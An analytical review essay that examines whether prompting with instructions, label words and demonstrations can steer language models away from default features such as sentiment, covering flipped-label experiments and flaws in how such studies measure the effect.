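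Other prompts in the 2023 experiment have flaws that may have affected the scores:

- The instruction for review length tells the model to predict whether a review is *longer* than 40 words, then assigns 1 to the shorter ones. It brought length to 18.9%, against 72.3% with label words.
- The instruction for negation assigns 1 to sentences without negation words, but the label words put "yes" after "Negation?" in place of 1. Unless the researchers also swapped the labels in the demonstrations, one of the two contradicts them.
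- The explanations for capital letters in online comments are printed identically for both labels. Each states that the comment contains a word in capitals, and only the digit at the end differs.

In text-davinci-002, explanations raised the score for capital letters only from 51.2% to 52.0%, while every other toxicity feature reached at least 87.9%. The flaw in the capital-letter explanations may explain this gap. If the researchers used the explanations as printed, the model had nothing to learn from them, and the score is not evidence that explanations fail for capital letters.

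### Can prompting align the model with the user?

Si and colleagues write in their introduction that "simple prompting methods cannot systematically align the model with user intention", but their practical advice says that for instruction-tuned models "all interventions can be effective". The two statements are compatible only if "systematically" means "on every feature". Each intervention took text-davinci-002 above 90% on at least one competing feature, but none did so on all of them.

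Prompting would not always override text-davinci-002's preference even if the user knew which of the four interventions worked best for each of the 18 competing features or groups of features in the results. With the best intervention, the model would follow the competing feature more than 90% of the time in six cases: the source of a review, the genre of a sentence pair, the opening word of a question, and the race, religion and length features in online comments. In eight others, it would do so between 50% and 90% of the time. In the remaining four (punctuation, particular words and capital letters in reviews, and word overlap in question answering), it would still follow the dataset's label more often than not. A real user would do worse, because the best intervention varied by feature and the user would need test data to identify it.

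The results show that no single intervention was reliable on these two models, but they don't establish that prompting cannot override a feature bias. Si and colleagues never combined the interventions, though a user could easily put an instruction, matching label words and disambiguating examples in the same prompt. They also tried essentially one wording of each intervention per feature, and some of those wordings were poor.

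An earlier experiment on the same two models had more encouraging results. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used simple sentences with two features each, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. The prompt gave one example of each class, which didn't show which feature determined the class, and an instruction that either named that feature or didn't. When the instruction named it, human participants were perfect on five of the six features, and text-davinci-002 came close to human performance. Davinci and the smaller instruction-tuned models did poorly, so neither size nor instruction tuning was enough by itself.

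Tamkin and colleagues also removed the instruction and presented up to twenty examples, revealing the right answer after each one. Text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people at identifying which feature mattered. It still fell short of an ideal learner that answers perfectly once the examples rule out the alternatives.

This doesn't contradict the failures with punctuation. Tamkin and colleagues chose features of meaning and left out full stops and capital letters because they thought these might be much easier for people to represent than for models. The models also didn't seem to have a strong default to overcome. The only one that Tamkin and colleagues mention was in the human participants, who used negation every time, even when the instruction didn't name the feature. Their result shows that text-davinci-002 could follow a clear request about an easy feature when it had little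 competing preference.

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing a combined prompt in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. The paper is mainly about a training method, but for comparison they also prompted three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, with four random examples and an instruction to focus on a named feature. The task again set genre against inference. They tied each genre to one of the three inference labels, so a model told to focus on genre had to give that genre's label, however the two sentences were related.

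The prompted models did not appear to switch to labelling by genre. In one set of tests, Lamb and colleagues used genres that were absent from the examples and varied how often the genre's label matched the correct inference label, from 90% of the time down to 10%. Nothing indicated which label belonged to a new genre, so no model could have scored well, but one that had stopped labelling by inference should have scored about the same on every version of the test. Instead, the prompted models' accuracy on genre fell as the two labels matched less often, as it would if they were still labelling by inference regardless of the instruction.

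Text-davinci-002, by contrast, reached 75.8% on genre with an instruction alone. The models and prompts differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the labels may partly explain the gap. Si and colleagues used bare digits as labels with their instruction. Lamb and colleagues kept the inference labels in words, so the model was told to classify by genre but had to answer with words that describe inference.

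### Would better prompts have solved the problem?

The most recent evidence comes from models that read images, and it addresses the objection about poor wording. Gavrikov and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna search for the best wording for each cue instead of relying on handwritten prompts. The search started from a neutral question and a targeted one such as "Which option best describes the left half of the image?", and they tested the winning prompts on kinds of object not used in the search.

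As with source and punctuation, prompting worked better for some features than others. Under a neutral prompt, Google's Gemma 4 12B named the photographed object over the written word 93.4% of the time. A targeted prompt raised its choice of the written word from 6.6% to 98.7%, and the other three models tested also ended above 98%. Prompts that targeted one half of a picture worked at least as well. Prompts had less effect when one picture partly covered another. Gemma had almost no preference to begin with, choosing the front picture 51.9% of the time, and the best prompts raised this only to 75.7% for the front picture and reached 68.1% for the one behind. In a test that put a different picture in each colour channel, the share of choices for the red picture fell slightly under the prompt that targeted it, from 29.1% to 27.9%.

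Prompting almost completely overrode an extreme default preference but shifted a nearly even one by only 20 to 24 points, even with wording that another model had optimised, so poor prompts cannot explain all such failures. Model size seems to help somewhat. Across five Qwen 3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, larger ones generally responded better to targeted prompts, though the response also depended on the cue.

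Examples did far worse than instructions. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the same four models five pictures with answers that followed the intended cue. Every picture contained competing objects, so all five were disambiguating examples. A single sentence of instruction had raised the rate of choosing the written word to over 98%. The five examples raised it only to 39.1% for Gemma 4 12B, and the other three models chose the written word less often than they had without any examples.

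Sometimes the examples changed a model's behaviour greatly without conveying the rule. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, had no real preference between the top and bottom halves of a picture. Five examples labelled by the bottom half raised its choice of the bottom from 51.1% to 95.4%. Five examples labelled by the top half also pushed it towards the bottom, cutting its choice of the top from 48.9% to 4.6%.

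## Is the model unable to use the intended feature, or does it ignore the request?

Eight disambiguating examples raised text-davinci-002's use of final punctuation only to 2.0%. The model may have been unable to tell which reviews ended in an exclamation mark, which would have left sentiment as the only rule it could apply. Or it may have been able to tell but ignored the request and labelled by sentiment anyway.

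A better prompt might still work if the model can detect the intended feature, but if it can't, the user needs a different model or, for a feature like final punctuation, a line of ordinary code that checks the last character. Feature accuracy can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the labels. A model that can't detect punctuation and labels by sentiment gives the same labels as one that detects punctuation but still labels by sentiment.

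In an appendix, Si and colleagues suggest that their prompts did little to make models use word overlap because it is harder for models to recognise than genre. They did not test this, and one of their baselines is evidence against it. With no intervention, davinci followed word overlap rather than entailment on 69.5% of the tests, which would be difficult without detecting overlap or something closely correlated with it. The suggestion may still hold for text-davinci-002, which never followed overlap on much more than half of the tests, whatever the prompt.

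The same experiments suggest that text-davinci-002 can judge length but doesn't always use it when asked. With explanations in the prompt, the model classified by length on 96.4% of the tests with online comments, where the competing feature was toxicity, but on only 57.4% of those with reviews, where it was sentiment. A model that couldn't judge length should have failed on both. The comparison is rough, since comments and reviews also differ in other ways.

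### When 50% means a constant answer

A rise in score from 1% to 50% may mean that the model has stopped using either feature. On a test with 600 favourable reviews ending in a full stop and 600 unfavourable ones ending in an exclamation mark, a model that gives every review the same label also scores 50%.

If *a* is the share of the favourable reviews that the model labels 1, and *b* is the share of the unfavourable ones, then

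$$\text{accuracy on punctuation} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - a}{2}$$

The score is 50% whenever *a* and *b* are equal, whether both are 0, 0.5 or 1. The table compares five imaginary models on this test. Its last column gives their accuracy on reviews like those in the demonstrations, where both features point to the same label.

| Model | Favourable reviews labelled 1 | Unfavourable reviews labelled 1 | Accuracy on punctuation | Accuracy where the features agree |
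|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sentiment | 600 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Follows punctuation | 0 | 600 | 100% | 100% |
| Follows each half of the time | 300 | 300 | 50% | 100% |
| Guesses | 300 | 300 | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers 1 | 600 | 600 | 50% | 50% |

Counting the answers separately for each kind of review shows whether the model always gives the same answer. Adding reviews on which the features agree also helps distinguish a model that is guessing from one that is mixing the two rules.

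Si and colleagues' paper includes neither check. With explanations, text-davinci-002 scored 49.5% on punctuation. By the formula, the gap between *a* and *b* shrank from 98 percentage points to 1, so the model had stopped labelling by sentiment, but we can't tell from the score what it did instead. Of the 36 scores for explanations that favoured a competing feature, eight are within two points of 50%, and any of these could be a collapse.

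Si and colleagues calibrated the labels, which should make constant answers less likely, but later work shows that calibration often fails to prevent them. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* examined five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. With "circle" and "square" as label words and eight demonstrations, all five models answered "circle" to nearly all of the 200 test sentences. Across the label words tested, the "N/A" calibration that Si and colleagues used repaired only 16 of 45 such collapses. Subtracting the average log-odds of the whole test batch restored an even split in all 45, but accuracy recovered in only 36. In the other nine, the corrected log-odds still carried no information about the sentence.

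In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found that the "N/A" method could make label bias worse, especially in instruction-tuned models. They also proposed measuring uneven performance directly by dividing the standard deviation of a model's per-class accuracies by its overall accuracy. With two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and a model that is equally accurate on both classes scores 0. With eight demonstrations, the measure was still around 0.4. For a model with 50% overall accuracy, that would mean 70% on one class and 30% on the other.

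### Testing a feature on its own

An experimenter can distinguish inability from non-compliance by testing the intended feature when no other feature conflicts with it. In the running example, all sixteen demonstrations could be favourable reviews, labelled 1 if they end in an exclamation mark and 0 if they end in a full stop. The test reviews would also all be favourable, so sentiment would not help the model choose a label. A model that scored 95% on this test and 2% when the features conflicted would be able to use punctuation but would not be using it when sentiment pointed to the other label. If a model scored 50% on both tests, the experimenter could not tell which feature it prefers.

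Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this control before Si and colleagues did. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, they fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on sentences in which a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. One task paired a main verb ending in "-ing" with the presence of the word "the". Before measuring any preference, they trained each model on each feature separately. If the correlation between a model's predictions and the correct labels fell below 0.7, they discarded that model's results for that feature. They also dropped some candidate features, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites, because most of the models couldn't learn them even in isolation.

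The control showed that models needed far less pretraining data to be able to use grammatical features than to prefer them. Most models passed most of the single-feature tests, including ones pretrained on only a million words. But only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, showed a consistent preference for grammatical features when the training data left the choice open, and even it often used the surface feature. Without the control, the smaller models' reliance on surface features could have been mistaken for an inability to use grammatical ones.

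Warstadt and colleagues also measured how much evidence it took to change the preference. A model pretrained on a billion words switched to the grammatical feature once between 0.1% and 0.3% of its fine-tuning examples contradicted the surface feature. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%. The models were fine-tuned on thousands of sentences, so these percentages don't carry over to a prompt with sixteen demonstrations.

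### Telling a model to give the opposite answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, included a similar control in a test of instruction following. They gave five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each question twice. One prompt asked for the usual answer, and the other asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. They used three wordings of each prompt and no demonstrations.

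The share of usual answers given under the unusual instruction would be a poor measure of non-compliance, because a model that can't solve the problem rarely gives the right answer under any instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that the model answered correctly when asked normally:

$$\text{failure rate} = P\big(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y\big)$$

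Here *y* is the correct answer, *ŷ*ˢ is the model's answer to the standard instruction, and *ŷ*ⁿˢ is its answer to the non-standard one. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and still gives the correct answer to 20 of those 80 when told to give a wrong one, its failure rate is 25%.

The table gives the failure rates in per cent, averaged over the three wordings.

| Task and dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
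|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option: RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| Wrong option: ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| Wrong option: OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Opposite sentiment: social media | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
| Opposite sentiment: film reviews | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
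| Opposite sentiment: financial news | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| Twice the answer: MAWPS | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Twice the answer: Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| Twice the answer: MultiArith | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The smallest model correctly identified the sentiment of 93.40% of the financial sentences when asked normally. When told to give the opposite sentiment, it still gave the true one for 97.67% of the sentences it had classified correctly. An inability to detect sentiment therefore can't explain why it failed to follow the instruction.

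The model might still have been unable to *reverse* the sentiment. Thinking mode was off, and on the sentiment task Farajidizaji and Raina compared only the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first token, so a model could not work out the true sentiment in writing and then swap it. With only two labels, a failed attempt at reversal also looks the same as no attempt. The arithmetic task is more informative because a model that tried to double the answer and made a mistake would usually produce a third number. Returning the original answer suggests that it did not double at all.

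The 9B model's results on financial news are stronger evidence of non-compliance. Its failure rate averaged 57.29%, close to chance, but the standard deviation across the three wordings was 47.46 points. A spread that large is possible only if the model failed on fewer than 7% of the sentences with at least one wording and on more than 80% with another. The model could therefore reverse sentiment, but whether it did depended on the prompt's wording.

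The control is less reliable for weak models. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2B model had a higher failure rate than the 0.8B model, although it answered more questions correctly. This may be partly because a model that guesses right under the standard instruction may well guess differently under the other one, and the measure then counts the change as compliance. The samples can also be very small. The 0.8B model solved only 8.70% of the 180 MultiArith problems, so its failure rate there is based on about sixteen problems.

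MultiArith is also the main exception to the improvement between 9B and 27B. The 27B model solved 97.04% of the problems, up from 78.33% for the 9B model, but its failure rate rose from 5.19% to 17.73%, or from about 7 problems to about 31. The rate varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 8.77 points, and the larger model's rate includes problems that the smaller one couldn't solve. Farajidizaji and Raina's measure shows when a model fails to follow the instruction but not why, so the cause of the increase is unknown.

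Their instructions also require a smaller change than classifying by punctuation instead of sentiment would. Each one tells the model to transform its usual answer in a known way. A model that reports the opposite sentiment still classifies by sentiment and changes only the last step. The 27B model's low failure rates show that instructions can change what a large model does with its default feature, but they don't show that instructions can make it use a different feature.

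This kind of compliance depends on more than model size. Murthy and Contractor (2024) tested models of 1 to 405 billion parameters in *KCIF* with simple instructions to modify an answer, such as changing its case or increasing a number. Performance dropped by 40% to 50% even for the large and frontier models of the time. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against habits from training, includes requests for deliberately incorrect answers. On the English versions of these requests, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.91 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.00.

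Reasoning before answering seems to help. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 58.42 on the same requests, compared with 21.86 for the non-thinking version. The benchmark does not test whether each model could answer each question correctly, but a model that couldn't would give wrong answers more often, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain low scores.

### Features that a model can detect but does not use

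A third possibility, between inability and non-compliance, is that the model can detect the intended feature but less readily than the competing one. A feature's extractability is how easily a classifier can read it from a model's internal representations. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) measures this as a description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's value for every sentence in a dataset to someone who already has the model's representations of those sentences. The values are sent in blocks, and a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts the next one. A classifier that learns the feature from few examples predicts the later blocks well, so fewer bits are needed to send them.

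Lovering and colleagues compared 20 pairs of features. In each, a grammatical rule such as subject–verb agreement always determined the label, and a shortcut such as sentence length usually matched it. They then fine-tuned models on data with different shares of counterexamples, from none to half, and recorded the smallest share at which a model classified almost perfectly. To predict that share, they used the ratio

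$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

where MDL is the description length, *s* is the shortcut and *t* is the target feature. A high ratio means that the target is easy to read compared with the shortcut.

The models needed fewer counterexamples when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for Google's T5. Both models had learned every target feature with over 99% accuracy when tested on it alone, so inability cannot explain the cases where they relied on the shortcut.

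In an artificial version of the task, a small network trained on sequences of numbers had to ignore whether a 2 was present. The share of counterexamples it needed in its training data varied greatly with the true rule. A share of 0.1% was enough when the rule was that the sequence contained a 1, but when the rule was that the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large part of the data.

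Lovering and colleagues did not establish that extractability *causes* a model to use a feature. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended their finding to another kind of training, but Si and colleagues point out that applying the idea to in-context learning isn't straightforward. The idea would fit Si and colleagues' contrast between source and punctuation, since words throughout a review can reveal whether it concerns a film or a restaurant, while the final punctuation mark is a single character. But they did not measure how extractable either feature was.

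Finding information about punctuation in the model's activations would not show that the model could use it in its answers. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) reports that when models are given optimisation problems, their hidden states can contain information about a problem's features that the models cannot reliably state.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for information that comes entirely from the prompt. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters a long list of the words, in the order of a random walk across the grid. The models' internal representations of neighbouring words became more alike, so the models had encoded the layout. The researchers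 then gave up to ten examples of a rule in the prompt, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the models to apply the rule to another word.

The models did poorly, reaching about 40% on the smallest grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some exceeded 75%, so a large part of the difficulty was in using the layout they had encoded rather than in learning the rule. Lepori and colleagues call information that a model encodes but struggles to use "inert". Commercial reasoning models, which can work through the layout in writing before they answer, did better, but even the best were not reliable.

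## Can examples alone make a model reverse what its labels mean?

In the experiments so far, the prompt always gave some support to the model's default feature. Underspecified demonstrations fit both features, and when eight of the sixteen examples were disambiguating, the sentiment rule still fit the other eight. Researchers can remove that support by flipping the label in every demonstration. Favourable reviews are then labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", so the ordinary reading of the task fits none of the demonstrations.

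Suppose a prompt contains 32 such reviews, half of them favourable. The labels' usual meanings match none of the examples, answering "positive" every time matches 16, and the reversed meanings match all 32. A learner that chose the rule with the fewest mistakes would reverse its answers. If a model doesn't, what it learned before it saw the prompt must be outweighing the examples. A hypothesis's prior is the weight the model gives it before reading the examples. Here, the hypothesis is that "positive" has its usual meaning.

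Following flipped labels is in one way easier than switching to a different feature, because the model can still classify by sentiment and only has to write the opposite word. If it classifies well when the labels are correct, an inability to judge sentiment can't explain why it fails to follow flipped ones. Unlike in the tests where an instruction asked for the opposite sentiment, the model can learn that the labels are swapped only from the examples.

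Most studies score the answers against the true labels, so a lower score means more reversal. A model that gets 80% right when its examples have correct labels should get about 20% if it reverses completely. A score near 50% is as ambiguous here as it was for punctuation.

### Larger models reversed more of their answers

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested five families of models on two-class tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, 16 per class, under the neutral headings "Input" and "Output". The researchers varied the share of flipped labels from 0% to 100%.

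When every label in the examples was flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A complete reversal would have brought it to 9.7%, so the model reversed most of its answers. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters. It fell no further than chance for the original GPT-3 models, including davinci, and changed little for the small models in the other families.

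Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's usual meaning emerges with scale. Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model at an estimated 175 billion parameters, doesn't fit this conclusion well. The researchers class it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes their argument partly circular. Davinci also scored no better than chance on two of the tasks when the labels were correct, so it had no above-chance accuracy to reverse on those tasks.

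In Si and colleagues' tests, the same model, text-davinci-002, followed final punctuation only 2.0% of the time after eight disambiguating examples. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the flipped-label prompts contained four times as many contradicting examples and used meaningful words as labels instead of digits. Still, they suggest that examples could more easily change which word the model used for a sentiment than stop it from classifying by sentiment.

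Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to reverse what its labels mean. Even with every label flipped, the accuracy of the tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. A general decline in learning from examples doesn't explain this, since the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". Tuning seems to have helped the model learn new labels while making it rely more on the meanings of familiar ones.

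The labels' familiar meanings were the main obstacle for medium-sized models too. On film reviews, text-curie-001 did 74 points worse at learning flipped labels than at learning "foo" and "bar", although the two tasks differ only in the label words.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, found the same pattern in Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations on five tasks. The larger models lost the most accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and was seldom worse than guessing. This held for both base and chat models.

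They also offer a mathematical explanation, in which small models attend only to the most important features of a text and large ones cover more features, including irrelevant ones. Large models therefore pick up more of the noise in a prompt, such as wrong labels. But a complete set of flipped labels isn't noise, because it follows a perfectly consistent rule. In the simpler of the paper's two models, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ is

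$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \, x_i^{\top} U x_q$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $M$ demonstrations and their numerical labels, and $U$ is a matrix that pretraining has fixed. A smaller model has a simpler $U$. Changing the sign of every label changes the sign of the prediction whatever $U$ is, so this model reverses completely at every size. The theory may explain why large models are more sensitive to scattered mistakes, but it can't explain why small ones resist a consistent swap.

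### The answers can reverse while confidence stays low

Accuracy alone doesn't show how firmly a model has adopted the new labels. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured both accuracy and confidence in Llama and Falcon models, most of them between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They tested every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that would fit in the prompt.

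The models could learn flipped labels to some extent, with accuracy significantly better than guessing. Kossen and colleagues say that this contradicts the earlier claim that small models don't change their predictions at all. But the models remained less certain than they were with correct labels, and the gap stopped closing as the number of demonstrations grew. The measure of uncertainty was entropy,

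$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log p(y)$$

where *p(y)* is the probability of label *y*. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads it evenly.

On film reviews, with as many demonstrations as would fit, the entropy of Llama 2 70B's predictions was 0.17 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from a 99–1 split between the two labels to a 94–6 split. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.52, which is like going from 99–1 to about 74–26. On news topics, however, the larger model lost more confidence than the smaller one, with a difference of 1.00 compared with 0.75.

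Kossen and colleagues infer that pretraining has a permanent effect on a model that examples cannot overcome. Their evidence for a lasting effect on confidence is good, but it doesn't show that the effect is permanent, because the plateau might not continue past the longest prompt these models could accept. The loss of confidence may also do little harm in classification, since a user who takes the more probable label gets the same answer from a 94–6 split as from a 99–1 split.

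Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples, but made no difference when there were many. The order of the examples mattered throughout. In another experiment, the researchers put equal numbers of correctly labeled and flipped examples in one prompt, and the answers leaned toward whichever labels came last. A model that treated the examples purely as evidence about a fixed rule would have given the same answers in either order.

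### A measure that can only be zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with one, two, four or eight examples. The paper says that examples "decisively" cannot override what labels mean in models of this size. Its main evidence is that every model had a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero on every task.

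The rate is zero because of how Krishna Kumar defines it:

$$\text{override rate} = P\big(f(x) = y \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = \phi(y)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the model's answer, *y* is the true label and *φ(y)* is the flipped label. An answer counts only if it matches both labels, which is impossible because they always differ, so every model scores zero. For a favourable review, the true label is POS and the flipped label is NEG. A model that had learned the reversal perfectly would answer NEG and score zero, as would a model that ignored the examples and answered POS. The same is true of the tasks with three or four labels, where each label moves to the next in a cycle and none stays the same.

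The ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. The table gives them for SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, as percentages of answers that match the true label.

| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
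| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 63.8 | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 84.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The paper concentrates on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Eight flipped examples reduced the model's agreement with the ordinary labels from 90.4% to 47.4%, so 52.6% of its answers agreed with the flipped labels, which is close to chance. The examples largely stopped the model from labelling in the ordinary way but didn't get it to label in the opposite way, though the average doesn't show what it did instead.

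The base version of the same model agreed with the flipped labels on 62.6% of the sentences. A complete reversal would have given 91.9%, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the claim that examples cannot override a label's meaning. At the other extreme, Gemma 3 4B still gave the true label for 81.6% of the sentences.

A single flipped example sometimes raised accuracy. Gemma 3 1B went from 48.9% without examples to 84.0% with one flipped example. Presumably the example showed the model what an answer should look like, and the model then chose between POS and NEG by their usual meanings.

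On tasks with more than two labels, an answer can also match neither the true label nor the flipped one. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sorted news articles into four topics after eight examples with flipped labels, 43.9% of its answers were correct and 20.8% matched the flipped label. The remaining 35.3% matched neither, which looks more like inconsistent labeling than adherence to the original labels.

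Krishna Kumar also argues that correct examples only refine what a model would have answered anyway, because the answers with and without examples tend to agree. On SST-2 they agreed 89.8% of the time, but both sets of answers were more than 90% accurate, so they had to agree on most sentences. The results on QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may or may not mean the same, are evidence against this argument. There the examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and the answers with and without examples agreed only 34.9% of the time, less often than two unrelated classifiers with those accuracies would have. So examples can change most of a model's answers when the labels keep their usual meanings.

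### Copying a label is not the same as reversing it

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) seems to show the opposite, that demonstrated labels easily override meaning. Liu gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. Their accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrated labels were balanced.

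When Liu labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu concludes that a model treats the labels in the prompt as the full list of permitted answers.

The models had apparently recognised the dogs. Liu read out the favoured answer at successive layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found that it was correct almost 100% of the time in the middle layers, but 0% of the time a few layers later. In Pythia 1B, Liu replaced the attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt that had correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had under the correct prompt. This is good evidence that the demonstrations interfered with the answer after the models had computed it.

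A model can fail Liu's test without reversing the labels. If it labels every animal "cat", it scores 0% on dogs and 100% on cats, or 50% on a balanced test. To follow flipped labels, it must distinguish the animals and label dogs "cat" and cats "dog". Liu did not test flipped labels.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Flipped demonstrations contain both of the usual labels, so a model restricted to the labels in the prompt can still choose between them by their ordinary meanings. Liu's four-label test fits this explanation. When the demonstrations assigned "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" at random, the three models tested were still right 45% to 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

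Position also had a strong effect here. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last, just before the question, but changed nothing when it came first. If an experimenter flips only some of the labels, the results may therefore reflect where the correctly labelled examples were placed. Flipping every label avoids this problem.

### Learning measured from a low starting point

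Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, report that even models of about 1 billion parameters learn flipped labels. They compared ordinary transformers, such as Llama 3.2 1B, with state-space models and hybrids of the two. State-space models carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token. The study used 16 datasets and 4 to 32 demonstrations, with answers scored against the flipped labels.

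All the models scored higher with examples than without, and the transformers gained most from additional demonstrations. But the scores without examples were probably low. A model that labels 70% of texts correctly without examples matches only 30% of the flipped labels. If flipped examples made it guess at random, it would match 50%, a gain of 20 points, even though it had learned nothing about the new labels.

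Examples may have made two of the models, Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, reverse what their labels mean. Both improved only marginally when the examples had correct labels, but their scores rose when the labels were flipped. Examples that merely disrupted a model's ordinary answers would produce a similar pattern, because disruption moves a score toward chance whether it starts above or below. Wang and colleagues show that flipped examples affect all these types of model, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the transformer design. The models' scores would have to rise above chance, as well as above their starting point, to show that the models had adopted the reversed labels.

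### Why do the studies disagree?

The number of demonstrations probably accounts for a large part of the disagreement. Krishna Kumar stopped at eight demonstrations, when accuracy on SST-2 was still falling for all eight models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 21 points between four and eight examples. The experiments that found clearer reversals used from 16 demonstrations to as many as the prompt could hold. Accuracy might not have kept falling with more examples, since Kossen and colleagues found that confidence leveled off, but the results at eight don't establish a limit.

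Model size affects how readily a model follows flipped labels within some families, but it explains little of the difference between families. After eight flipped examples on SST-2, the Gemma models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters followed the flipped labels on 33.1%, 18.4% and 37.0% of the sentences, so the 4-billion-parameter model resisted most. The Llama 3.1 8B base model's accuracy on the original labels fell further below chance on SST-2 than davinci's did on average across tasks, even though Llama is about one-twentieth the size and saw a quarter as many examples. SST-2 may be easier to reverse than the average task, but the two models also differ greatly in training, which parameter counts don't capture.

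Instruction tuning is a more consistent factor. On four of Krishna Kumar's five two-label tasks, the Llama base model ended with a lower score against the true labels than its tuned version. PaLM likewise ended with a lower score than Flan-PaLM. But text-davinci-002 reversed most of its answers even though it was also tuned to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues did not compare it with GPT-3 to measure the effect of instruction tuning because they could not tell how else the two models differed, so why it was an exception is unknown.

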